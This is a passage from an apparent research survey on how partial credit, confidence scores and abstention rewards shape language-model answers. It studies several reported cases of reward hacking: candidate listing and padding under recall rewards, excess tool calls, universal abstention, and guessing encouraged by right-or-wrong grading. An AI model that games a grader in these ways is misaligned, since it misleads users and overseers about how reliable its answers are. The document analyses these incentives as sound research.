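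*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses graded labels to train models to append a confidence from 0 to 10 to each sentence of a long answer. The prompt defines this number as how certain the model is that the sentence is "factually correct", with 10 meaning very likely correct. The fact-checker, another language model supplied with evidence, instead rates how correct the sentence is. It gives 10 if everything is accurate, 7 to 9 for minor problems and 4 to 6 for a mix of true and false details.

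In one example from the fact-checker's instructions, a sentence says that Einstein developed relativity as a professor in Zurich and received the 1921 Nobel Prize for it. The prize was actually for explaining the photoelectric effect, and the sentence gets a 6. A model that knew this would earn the most reward by stating a confidence of 6, even though the prompt's wording calls for 0 because the sentence has no chance of being fully correct.

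LoVeC's reward is the cross-entropy between confidence and rating, each divided by 10, so the best report is the expected rating. The published code also raises the reward to the power 1.5, which by itself has little effect. It would move the best report for the canal answer from 65% to about 65.3%, and for a sentence that is entirely right with probability 0.9 and entirely wrong otherwise, from 90% to about 92%. The eleven-point scale has a larger effect when the expected rating is near the maximum. A fully confident error is penalized so heavily that 10 is the best report only when the expected rating is above roughly 99%, and an expected rating of 97% is best reported as 9.

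The researchers also compared reward formulas, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rate the sentences of fixed texts. The table gives errors on a scale of 0 to 100, and its last column is a version of ECE for graded labels.

| Training | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 9.1 | 15.2 |
| Reward with plain distance | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Reward with squared distance | 7.0 | 8.7 |
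| Log reward (cross-entropy) | 5.7 | 2.5 |

Plain distance ranked last among the rewards, as expected, because it rewards reporting the median. But squared distance and cross-entropy share an optimum, so the gap between them must come from something else, such as how strongly each penalizes large errors during training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues credit cross-entropy's sharp penalty for overconfident errors and its status as a proper scoring rule, though squared distance is also a proper scoring rule.

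These results show that a model can learn to predict graded factuality, but not that sentences marked 6 are correct 60% of the time. A further test used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers are either right or wrong, so the two meanings of a confidence number coincide. On this test, the model trained with the log reward had an ECE of 6.3 points and an AUROC of 0.69, which suggests that its confidence numbers are still reasonably well calibrated but separate right from wrong answers only moderately well.

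The learned confidence number also depends on the fact-checker's scale. On 312 sentences, GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average of two human annotators. That supports the order of the ratings, but it can't show whether the Einstein sentence should get a 6 or a 4, and the confidence that earns the highest reward would change with the rating.

### Three ways to define the number

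The simplest remedy is to name the quantity in the prompt and score that same quantity. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* similarly argues that human forecasters need to know either the scoring function in advance or the quantity wanted, such as the mean. In reinforcement learning, naming the quantity in the prompt is not enough, because the reward determines which number training reinforces. LoVeC could keep its reward and ask for the expected factuality rating. Its users would then know what the number meant, but they still couldn't tell an answer certain to get half credit from one with equal chances of full credit and no credit.

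A trainer who wants the confidence number to be the probability of an event can choose a cutoff t and count an answer as right if it scores at least t. Under any proper scoring rule for binary outcomes, the best report is then the probability of reaching t. For the canal answer, this is 30% if t is 1 and 100% if t is 0.5. However, this method ignores differences between scores on the same side of the cutoff. With t at 1, a program certain to pass nine of ten tests gets the same 0% as one certain to pass none.

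The choice of cutoff can also decide which confidence method looks best. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested several methods on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to TriviaQA, grading each answer by its word overlap with reference answers. The probability the model assigned to its own text looked worse than the other methods when the cutoff was below 0.2, but best when it was above 0.8. They found no principled way to choose a cutoff, so they proposed checking only whether higher confidence goes with higher average scores. This avoids a cutoff but no longer tests whether 70% confidence matches a 70% success rate or an average score of 0.7.

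A strict label can also make confidence too low. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied labels that count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference. People judged 115 of 141 answers correct, but exact matching rejected 48 of those 115. The researchers had used such labels to adjust the models' confidence and choose among the adjustments. Compared with the raw confidence, the chosen adjustments improved the Brier score by 0.239 under exact matching but worsened it by 0.103 under human labels. If a system accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, using the adjusted confidence would have made it reject 57.4 more correct answers and 7.8 more wrong ones per 100 answers. A repeat on new questions found a much smaller Brier score loss of 0.017, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

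Feng and colleagues' grader, FactForm, again uses scores between 0 and 1, with two kinds of partial mark. An answer that supplies only some of the requested items gets 0.6 on the main part of the score if the retrieved evidence doesn't settle the matter. An answer gets 0.5 if the judge's verdict is uncertain. The 0.6 reflects incompleteness and the 0.5 reflects the grader's uncertainty, so a model trained to predict such scores would mix both with its own uncertainty about the answer.

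Asking the model for two numbers keeps more of the information. For the canal answer, it could state a 30% chance of full marks and an expected score of 65%. When the only possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, these two numbers determine the probability of each score. The chance of a half-mark is twice the difference between them, here 70%, and the remaining probability, here zero, is the chance of a score of 0. The pair also distinguishes a certain half-mark (0% and 50%) from a coin flip between full marks and zero (50% and 50%). A trainer can score the first number against whether the answer earned full marks and the second against the grade. If each number has its own proper scoring rule and the two rewards are added, neither number affects the other's reward, and reporting both honestly still earns the highest expected reward.

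With more than three possible scores, two numbers can't fully specify how likely each score is. Huang, Liu and colleagues therefore use a probability for every level of correctness. In one of their methods, which needs no training, a model repeatedly grades its own answer from 0 to 5, and the share of times it gives each grade becomes its confidence in that level. Averaged over five models, this reduced calibration error from 78.5 to 15.2 points on news summaries compared with a simpler self-evaluation, but raised it from 25.2 to 42.8 on questions whose answers are lists. The method also requires repeated model calls and gives the user several numbers to interpret instead of one.

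## How credit for near misses changes which answer is given

Credit for near misses can change the answer a model gives as well as the confidence it reports. Suppose someone asks how many of the ten patients in a small trial had a side effect, and the model assigns probability 0.40 to none, 0.25 to six and 0.35 to all ten. It has to reply with a single number. The number that earns the most expected credit depends on the grader, even though the model's beliefs stay the same.

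The table gives the average credit for five possible replies. The tolerance band in the last row gives full credit to any reply within 2 of the truth and no credit to others.

| Credit | Reply 0 | Reply 5 | Reply 6 | Reply 8 | Reply 10 | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 − distance/10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 1 − (distance/10)² | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 5 |
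| Band of ±2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 8 |

Average reward is highest for the mode, the most likely value, under exact match, and for the median when the reward falls in proportion to distance from the truth. Under the distance reward, raising the reply from 5 to 6 gains 0.1 if the truth is 6 or 10, which has a probability of 0.60, and loses 0.1 if the truth is 0. Raising it beyond 6 lowers the average reward, because it helps only if the truth is 10, which has a probability of 0.35. A reply of 6 receives 0.62 on average, although it is correct only a quarter of the time.

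With squared distance, the reply with the highest expected reward is the mean, 0.25 × 6 + 0.35 × 10 = 5. With the band, it is 8, which earns credit if the correct answer is either 6 or 10. In general, the best reply under a band is the midpoint of the interval of that width that holds the most probability. The model assigns no probability to either 5 or 8.

Squared and plain distance have the same targets here as for confidence reports. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* also covers tolerance bands and less familiar formulas. Percentage error, for example, favours low answers, because an error of a given size is penalised more when the true value is small. If the three possible values were 10, 16 and 20 instead of 0, 6 and 10, plain distance would favour 16 and percentage error would favour 10. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared two forecasters. One knew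 the process and reported its true mean, and the other wrote 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had the lower average error in both absolute and percentage terms.

### When the formulas agree

Credit for closeness doesn't always change the answer. If the model's beliefs are symmetric around a single peak, the mode, median and mean are the same value. Even without that symmetry, a model scored on plain distance earns most by giving a value it is more than 50% sure of, because that value is also the median. This doesn't hold for squared distance or bands. With a 60% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 3, squared distance favours 1.2, and a band of ±2 gives full credit for any reply from 1 to 2, whichever value is true.

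An exact-match reward elicits the most likely value only when the possible answers are distinct, like counts or names. A reply giving a length or a temperature almost never matches the true value to the last decimal. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021) cites a 2014 proof that no scoring formula makes the mode the best reply for every continuous distribution. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) shows that, under fairly weak conditions, asking for other quantities and calculating the mode from them doesn't work either. A trainer who wants the most likely value of a measured quantity therefore has to round or set a band, and the width of the band affects the answer. In the trial example, narrowing the band from ±2 to ±1 changes the best whole-number reply from 8 to 0 or 1.

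All four formulas also reward giving the same answer every time. Under squared distance, a model that replied 0, 6 and 10 in proportion to their probabilities would average 0.62, while a constant reply of 5 earns 0.81. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, note that squared-error rewards penalize this variation even when the uncertainty is real, and they propose scoring a whole set of replies together ("Scoring a whole distribution so that near misses count honestly"). Exact match has the same effect, since varied replies would average about 0.35 and a constant 0 earns 0.40. Under either kind of grading, a user who asks the question several times to see whether the replies agree may think the model is more certain than it is. With partial credit, the repeated reply can also be a number that the model gives little or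 no chance of being correct.

### When a hedged answer misleads

In the trial example, 5, 6 and 8 are all hedged answers, since each can earn the most credit without being the most likely number. Hedging in this way hides the model's uncertainty from the user. A user who reads only "six" can't tell whether the model is certain of six, whereas "probably none, but possibly six or all ten" would show what the model doesn't know.

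Hedging also differs from shading because the model can hedge without misstating any probability. If it replies "six" with 25% confidence, that confidence is accurate, but the user doesn't learn that another number had a 40% chance. If the trainer instead scores the confidence against the credit received, as in the previous section, the best confidence to report with "six" is 62% under plain distance. Under the band, the best reply is "eight" with 60% confidence, although eight is certainly wrong.

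Some users are better off with the hedged answer. Suppose a clinic must order a follow-up test for each affected patient before the trial records arrive. If one test too many is as bad as one too few, the clinic should order six, which will be off by 3.8 tests on average, compared with 5 if it orders none. Someone estimating total side effects across hundreds of such trials should use the mean, 5, for each, because the errors tend to cancel out. A tolerance band can also match what people need. Gneiting quotes the survival researchers Henderson, Jones and Stare, who argued that most people would call a prediction of two months reasonably accurate if the patient died between one and four months later.

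These answers mislead a user who wants to know what happened in this trial. "Six" has a 75% chance of being wrong, and the model could have given a more likely number. "Five" and "eight" contradict the model's information about the trial. A user who cares how far off the answer is benefits only if the formula matches the actual costs. If a missing test costs the clinic three times as much as a surplus one, the clinic should order ten tests, but a model trained on plain distance would still reply "six".

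However, exact match does not guarantee an informative answer. Its best reply, "none", suggests that the drug had no side effect, although the model gives a 60% probability that at least six of the ten patients had it. Any single number leaves out most of the information in the model's probability distribution, and the scoring formula determines which part the user gets.

Whether a hedged answer counts as a distortion therefore depends on what the user asked for, and ordinary questions often leave this unclear. Engelberg, Manski and Williams, whom Gneiting quotes, observed in 2009 that forecasters are usually asked for their "best prediction" without being told what "best" means, so some may report means and others medians or modes. If the question is "How many patients had the side effect?", most people would presumably take the reply as a claim about what happened, so a reward that favours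 5 leads to misinformation. But 5 would be a correct reply to "What is the expected number?" As with confidence numbers, the remedy is to specify which quantity the model should report and reward it for reporting that quantity.

### Middle grades on a rating scale

Near-miss credit is already used to train models to grade text. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge how closely responses in 47 language varieties match what a native speaker would write. The judge reads two responses to the same prompt and grades each from 1 to 5. For each response, it receives a reward of 1 for matching the human grade and 0.5 for being one grade off. It receives another 1 if its two grades rank the responses as the human grades do, including ties.

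Giving half credit for a grade that is one point off can make a middle grade the best choice, even when it is the least likely to be correct. Suppose a response has a 40% chance of deserving a 2, a 25% chance of a 3 and a 35% chance of a 4. A grade of 3 earns 0.25 + 0.5 × (0.40 + 0.35), or 0.625 on average, while a 2 earns 0.525 and a 4 earns 0.475. If only exact matches earned credit, the best choice would be 2, the most likely grade.

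Grades 1 and 5 have an additional disadvantage because each has only one neighbouring grade, so fewer near misses earn half credit. If the chances are 45% for a 5, 35% for a 4 and 20% for a 3, the best choice is a 4, which earns 0.675 on average against 0.625 for a 5. The human grades in the dataset average 3.8, so uncertain cases near the top of the scale may be common. However, as with plain distance, a grade with more than half the probability is always the best choice.

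Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with and without each part of the reward. Macro-F1 measures how well the judge identifies the responses that deserve each grade, averaged over the five grades. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs for which the judge's grades imply the right winner or a tie.

| Reward | Macro-F1 | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grade only | 37.1 | 58.3 |
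| Exact grade and half credit | 37.3 | 51.5 |
| Exact grade and ordering bonus | 37.1 | 60.5 |
| All three | 39.4 | 60.0 |

Adding only the half credit lowered preference accuracy by almost 7 points. A shift toward middle grades could explain this, since two responses that both get a 3 look tied even if people preferred one of them. The ordering bonus discourages such ties, and the drop nearly disappears when the reward includes it. But a judge that had largely stopped using the extreme grades would probably have lost macro-F1 too, and this judge's macro-F1 rose slightly. The comparison doesn't include how often each judge gave each grade, so it doesn't measure a shift toward the middle.

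A preference for middle grades would not by itself show that the reward was responsible either. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language models that grade text avoided the ends of the scale. But *PRAIB* (2026) found that five models reviewing scientific papers gave scores of 3 to 6, the most common among human reviewers, less often than people did, and gave 7 and 8 more often. None of these studies tested credit for near misses. A direct test would train two judges identically, except that only one gets half credit for near misses, and compare how often they give each grade to the same responses.

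### Vague answers and lists

In text, a single reply can cover several possibilities. "Some of the patients had the side effect" is true if the number is six or ten, which has a 60% chance. The most likely specific answer, "none", has a 40% chance. If the grader gives a true but vague answer more than two thirds of full marks, the vague answer has the higher expected score. Unlike "eight", it can be true, and it openly leaves the number unspecified. But it also omits information the model has, which is that only three numbers are possible. Graders that check the facts in long answers can create the same incentive ("Rubric grading and what it pays for caution and confidence").

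Listing several candidate answers can earn even more. If the grader only checks whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the reply, "0, 6, 10" always gets full marks, while "0" earns 0.40 on average. Several groups that trained models to answer questions using a search engine have reported this kind of behaviour.

*MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest report. The researchers first rewarded recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. The trained model added a lot of irrelevant information, and its answers became much longer. Subtracting a penalty for length shortened the answers considerably, but the researchers observed that the model could still exploit the reward "by employing enumeration", that is, by listing possible answers.

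This is partly because the penalty is zero until the answer is eight times as long as the reference. Each further doubling of length adds 0.2, up to a maximum of 0.8. If the reference has two words, the model can write sixteen words without penalty, enough for eight two-word candidates.

Wu and colleagues' third method replaced recall with a language model that judged each answer right or wrong. Accuracy was 34.7 points higher than with plain recall and 19.5 points higher than with the length penalty. The test may have favoured this method, because its judge was from the same model family and of the same size as the one used in training. But the padding and lists were visible in the answers themselves, so the evidence of a problem with recall doesn't depend on the judge.

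Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, saw a similar problem in preliminary experiments, where the model tended to write very long answers that were more likely to include the correct one. They describe the reward as exact match, but a strict exact match would give such answers zero, so their check presumably accepted any answer that contained the reference. They switched to a reward based on F1, which also counts the unnecessary words:

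F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

F1 reduces the gain from listing several answers, but a list can still score higher than a single answer. In the trial example, "0" scores 0.40 on average. The list "0, 10" contains the right number with probability 0.75 and scores 2/3 when it does, for an average of 0.50. Listing all three numbers always scores 0.50. In general, adding a second candidate of the same length raises the average score if it is more than half as likely as the first, provided that the two share no words and the model adds no connecting words such as "or".

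The evidence from training is more favourable to F1 than this calculation suggests. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared three rewards for training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model: exact match, F1, and a "cover" match that accepts any answer containing the reference. With the cover match, the model often wrote long answers that included extraneous information as well as the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of each trained model's answers that exactly matched the reference on three sets of questions that require combining several facts.

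| Training reward | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0 | 29.0 | 24.8 |
| Cover match | 53.4 | 51.8 | 46.4 |
| F1 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 |

A list of candidates fails an exact-match test, so a model that had learned to list answers would score badly on one. In the *R1-Searcher* results, the model trained with F1 beat the one trained on exact match on all three sets, even though exact match was the test. One possible reason is that the model was usually confident enough in one answer that a list would not have raised its expected F1. Partial credit may also have given it more to learn from on questions where fully right answers were rare, as the background section described. These results support F1 as a training reward, even though the reply with the highest expected F1 is sometimes a list.

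The same incentive appears when models choose actions instead of words. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. A reward for recall alone gave credit for each necessary call and did not penalize unnecessary ones. The trained model made 18.3 calls per question when about 3.2 were needed, and 97% of its attempts used up the allowed calls without producing an answer. With F1-based rewards, it made between 3.1 and 3.2 calls, and almost none of its attempts ran out of calls before answering.

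Listing answers is not a distortion if the user asks for a list. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) trained a model to give a fixed number of candidates, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the correct candidates and subtracts the average squared error of the confidences. In the trial example, a model asked for two candidates would do best to reply "0 (40%), 10 (35%)". It can't earn more by adding further candidates, and the user sees how likely each one is.

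For medical diagnosis, where several conditions may be plausible for one patient, Puri and colleagues asked for three candidates. They compared these lists with sets of three separate replies from a model trained to give one diagnosis and a confidence. The score for correct diagnoses per set rose from 0.65 to 0.77, but the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%. The reward gives the same credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list, so it doesn't encourage the model to put the most likely one first. On short programming problems, by contrast, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%.

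## Credit for saying "I don't know"

A model can earn credit by giving a midpoint or a list instead of its most likely answer. If it says "I don't know", it gives no answer at all, and the trainer has to decide how to score that. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading gives it zero, the same as a wrong answer. Any higher score is partial credit, and its size determines how likely the model must be to answer correctly before answering scores higher on average than abstaining.

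Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k, and abstention earns c. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which exceeds c when

p > (c + k)/(1 + k).

With a wrong-answer penalty of k = 1 and no credit for abstaining (c = 0), answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above 50%. Raising the abstention credit to 0.5 moves this threshold to 75%. A trainer can also set the threshold at 75% by using a penalty of 3 with no abstention credit, or an abstention credit of 0.75 with no penalty.

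### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When c and k are both zero, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods after training. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under a right-or-wrong grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

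Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with benchmarks, the public tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, so benchmarks can encourage a model to guess even if its own training reward is different. They argue for this indirect effect but did not train models to test it.

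A later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. Giving each abstention more than about 0.08 of the credit for a correct answer would reverse the order, because GPT-5-mini abstained much more often.

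### Stating the target in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold, which they call a confidence target, into the question. The model's instructions are to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns 0. With k = t/(1 − t) and c = 0, the formula above gives a threshold of t. A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper lists 2 for the 75% target, an error that the 2026 paper corrects.) Some exams already penalize errors and include this in their instructions, such as India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

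When no confidence target is stated, a bold model does best if the penalty for errors is low and a cautious one does best if it is high, so no model is best at every penalty unless it is always right. Stating a target t makes the best behaviour the same in every case, which is to answer when the probability of being correct, p, exceeds t and abstain otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The model doesn't have to write a probability, and researchers can check its behaviour by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets.

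In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, telling the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, from 0 to 0.9. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. At 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored better by never answering.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. This lowered every model's accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to reject the method. But when the prompt stated scoring equivalent to a penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too.

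*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models responded much less to stated scoring. The researchers gave 11 models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties from 1 to 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 90% right averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0. The main results come from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that these models mostly solve, so they had less reason to abstain than on SimpleQA. Neither group trained these models on the stated rule, so the results show only how well existing models follow instructions about scoring.

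### How near-miss credit erodes the threshold

All of this assumes that a wrong answer earns nothing or loses points. Suppose instead that there is no penalty and that wrong answers earn h on average, because some of them are close. Answering then earns p + (1 − p)h, which exceeds c when

p > (c − h)/(1 − h).

If c is 0.5 and h is 0.4, the threshold is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. The trainer chose c to discourage answers with less than a 50% chance of being right, but an answer with a 20% chance now earns more on average than abstaining. Once h reaches c, the threshold is zero and the abstention rule has no effect. The table shows the threshold for other values of c and h.

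| Credit for abstaining | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.4 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 69% | 58% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 88% | 83% | 80% |

A trainer who knows h, the average credit for a wrong answer, can restore a confidence threshold of t by giving abstention a credit of t + (1 − t)h. For a 50% threshold with h at 0.4, the credit is 0.7. However, h varies between questions. A credit of 0.7 sets the threshold at 70% for a question that asks for a name, where near misses earn nothing, but at 25% for one where wrong answers earn 0.6 on average. With the grader that deducts 0.1 for each year of error, a model that knows the Suez Canal's opening date to within two years will score at least 0.8 by answering, so it would never abstain.

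The effect is larger when the model can choose a hedged answer. In the trial example from the previous section, the most likely answer, "none", has only a 40% chance of being right, so the best reply under exact-match grading with an abstention credit of 0.5 is "I don't know". With plain-distance credit, "six" earns 0.62, so the reward favours a number that is probably wrong over an honest abstention. Under the tolerance band, the reward favours "eight", to which the model assigns zero probability.

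Kalai and colleagues found a similar problem in WildBench, a benchmark in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under the grading instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't meaningfully help gets 3 or 4. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" may get the lower score. If it does, a model scores higher by giving a fair but flawed answer than by abstaining, even when it is certain that the answer contains an error.

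### A fixed three-way reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". This second scheme sets c = −1 and k = 1 in the formula, which gives a threshold of zero. They trained with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

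When Llama 3.1 8B could consult retrieved documents, the model trained with the two-way reward answered 60.3% of CRAG questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. The model trained with the three-way reward answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 24.0%. If the two models differ only in which questions they answer, the extra abstentions replaced answers that were right about 16% of the time, well below the threshold.

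Wei and colleagues also varied the credit for abstaining. The thresholds in the table follow from the formula, and the other columns show the trained models' results on CRAG.

| Credit for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with the credit, as the formula predicts, but the models did not match the predicted thresholds exactly. Raising the credit from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones, so the removed answers were right roughly 63% of the time, which lies between the thresholds for those two credits. Raising it from −0.5 to 0 removed answers that were right only about 13% of the time, which a threshold of 25% should already have excluded.

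Wei and colleagues conclude that a credit of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, because it produces the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But that difference is the same formula as the reward with a credit of 0, so the model trained on that reward has an advantage. For a user who values an abstention at half a right answer, the model trained with a credit of 0.5 scores higher, at about 52 against 49.

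### When abstaining earns full marks

If c is 1, the threshold is 100% whatever the penalty. Abstaining always earns full marks, while answering does so only when the answer is right, so no policy can earn more than one that always abstains. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with this property, since any reply that doesn't contradict the retrieved documents earns 1, including an abstention (see "Rubric grading and what it pays for caution and confidence").

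The training objective prevents universal abstention by also penalising the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. Under such a penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so they keep their relative proportions. If the starting model was right 30% of the time, wrong 60% and abstained 10%, removing all the wrong answers would leave it right 75% of the time and abstaining 25%. Without the penalty, the objective would not favour right answers over "I don't know".

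Wei and colleagues tried giving full marks for abstaining on selected questions. They sampled 256 answers to each question from the untrained model. If none was right, abstaining on that question earned 1 during training and any other reply earned −1, even a right answer the model had since learned. Adding this rule to the three-way reward lowered the difference between right and wrong answers on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7 points. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to the list of unknown questions staying fixed while the model learned.

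A model can also learn to abstain on everything even when another policy would earn more reward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with no credit for abstaining and penalties between 0 and 20. At a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle, earning 0. The model they trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 when they scored it with a penalty of 20, so training at 20 had missed a better policy. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse under fixed three-way rewards and traces it to how GRPO compares the replies in a group (see "How the training algorithm can override the reward, and how separate signals help").

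### Objections to abstention thresholds

A fixed reward trains the model to use one confidence threshold for answering, but wrong answers harm some users more than others. On the logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty for errors averaged 0.84 when errors were not penalized and −2.36 when each one carried a penalty of 20. Stating the threshold in the question would let one model serve both cases, if training can teach it to adjust to the stated threshold.

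The first attempts to train a model to adjust how often it abstains to a stated target or penalty largely failed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trained a model on Kalai and colleagues' prompt with randomly chosen targets. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the target, and it refused too often even at a target of 0. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on competition mathematics with the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across penalties, while the rates of models trained separately for each penalty varied by 34 points.

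In October 2026, He, He and colleagues trained a single model to follow stated targets after changing the training algorithm and the scale of the reward (*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*). The earlier failures therefore don't rule out using one model for users with different targets. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a target, so developers would still have to choose a default.

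A choice between answering and abstaining also gives the user less information than a probability. At a target of 75%, an answer may have a 76% or a 99% chance of being right, and the model may abstain when its best guess has a 70% chance. Asking again with other targets narrows the range of possible probabilities. Averaging the reward over all targets produces a proper scoring rule for a stated confidence (see "Rewards that score the answer and the confidence together").

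Kalai and colleagues reply that an answer can be harmful even when the model's stated confidence is well calibrated. For example, a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Some users ignore warnings of low confidence, so withholding such answers may protect them better. This is a good reason to abstain when the model has almost no idea, but a weaker one when the model is 70% confident in a guess that the user could easily check.

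The reward also depends on how the grader treats hedged replies such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess 1867". Suppose it counts such a reply as right if the year is right and as an abstention if the year is wrong. The reply then earns p + (1 − p)c on average. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, this is more than a plain answer earns and, if c is below 1, more than abstaining earns. The reward therefore favours adding "I'm not sure" to every uncertain answer, however likely it is to be right. If the grader instead counts every hedged reply as an abstention, a hedged reply earns only c even if the year is right, so the reward favours leaving out the hedge whenever a plain answer earns more on average than abstaining.

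Kalai and colleagues concede that three categories are too few to handle wording like "I would guess". They also cite evidence that language-model judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as right. Wei and colleagues checked their results with three different judges. The trained model's error rate on CRAG was between 18.2% and 20.2%, depending on the judge. That agreement is reassuring, but all three judges could misread hedged replies in the same way. Mohamadi and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by requiring the final answer field to contain either a solution or "I don't know".

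### A target for graded answers

The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. Multiplying all the rewards by 1 − t removes this problem, because a right answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining still earns 0. He and colleagues phase this scaling in during training, since applying it in full throughout can make it harder for the model to learn when to abstain. The fully scaled rewards are the payoffs of Schervish's bets from the section on scoring rules. They also extend to graded answers, where an answer with score s earns s − t and abstaining earns 0.

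The expected reward for answering is then m − t, so the model does better to answer when its expected score m exceeds the target t. For example, the two-part answer about the Suez Canal has an expected score of 0.65. Its expected reward is 0.15 at a target of 50% but −0.10 at a target of 75%, where the model does better to abstain.

Near-miss credit still weakens the incentive to abstain under this rule. Subtracting t from every answer's score has the same effect as giving t for abstention, so with t at 0.5 and h at 0.4, answering still scores better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 17%. The target is now a minimum expected score instead of a minimum chance of being right, which suits a user for whom a half-right answer has half the value. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers needs the grader to apply a cutoff first, so that an answer earns 1 − t if its score reaches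 the cutoff and loses t otherwise. In the trial example with a target of 50% and plain-distance credit, "six" earns 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12 on average under the graded rule. With the cutoff at full marks, even the likeliest answer, "none", loses 0.10 on average, so "I don't know" is again the best reply.

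## Rewards that score the answer and the confidence together

A stated probability gives the user more information than a choice between answering and abstaining, and under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its honest probability. But this holds for a fixed answer. In training, the same reward also affects which answer the model gives, so the model can improve its confidence score by choosing an answer whose outcome is easier to predict, and the easiest to predict is an answer that is certainly wrong.

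### Scoring only the confidence

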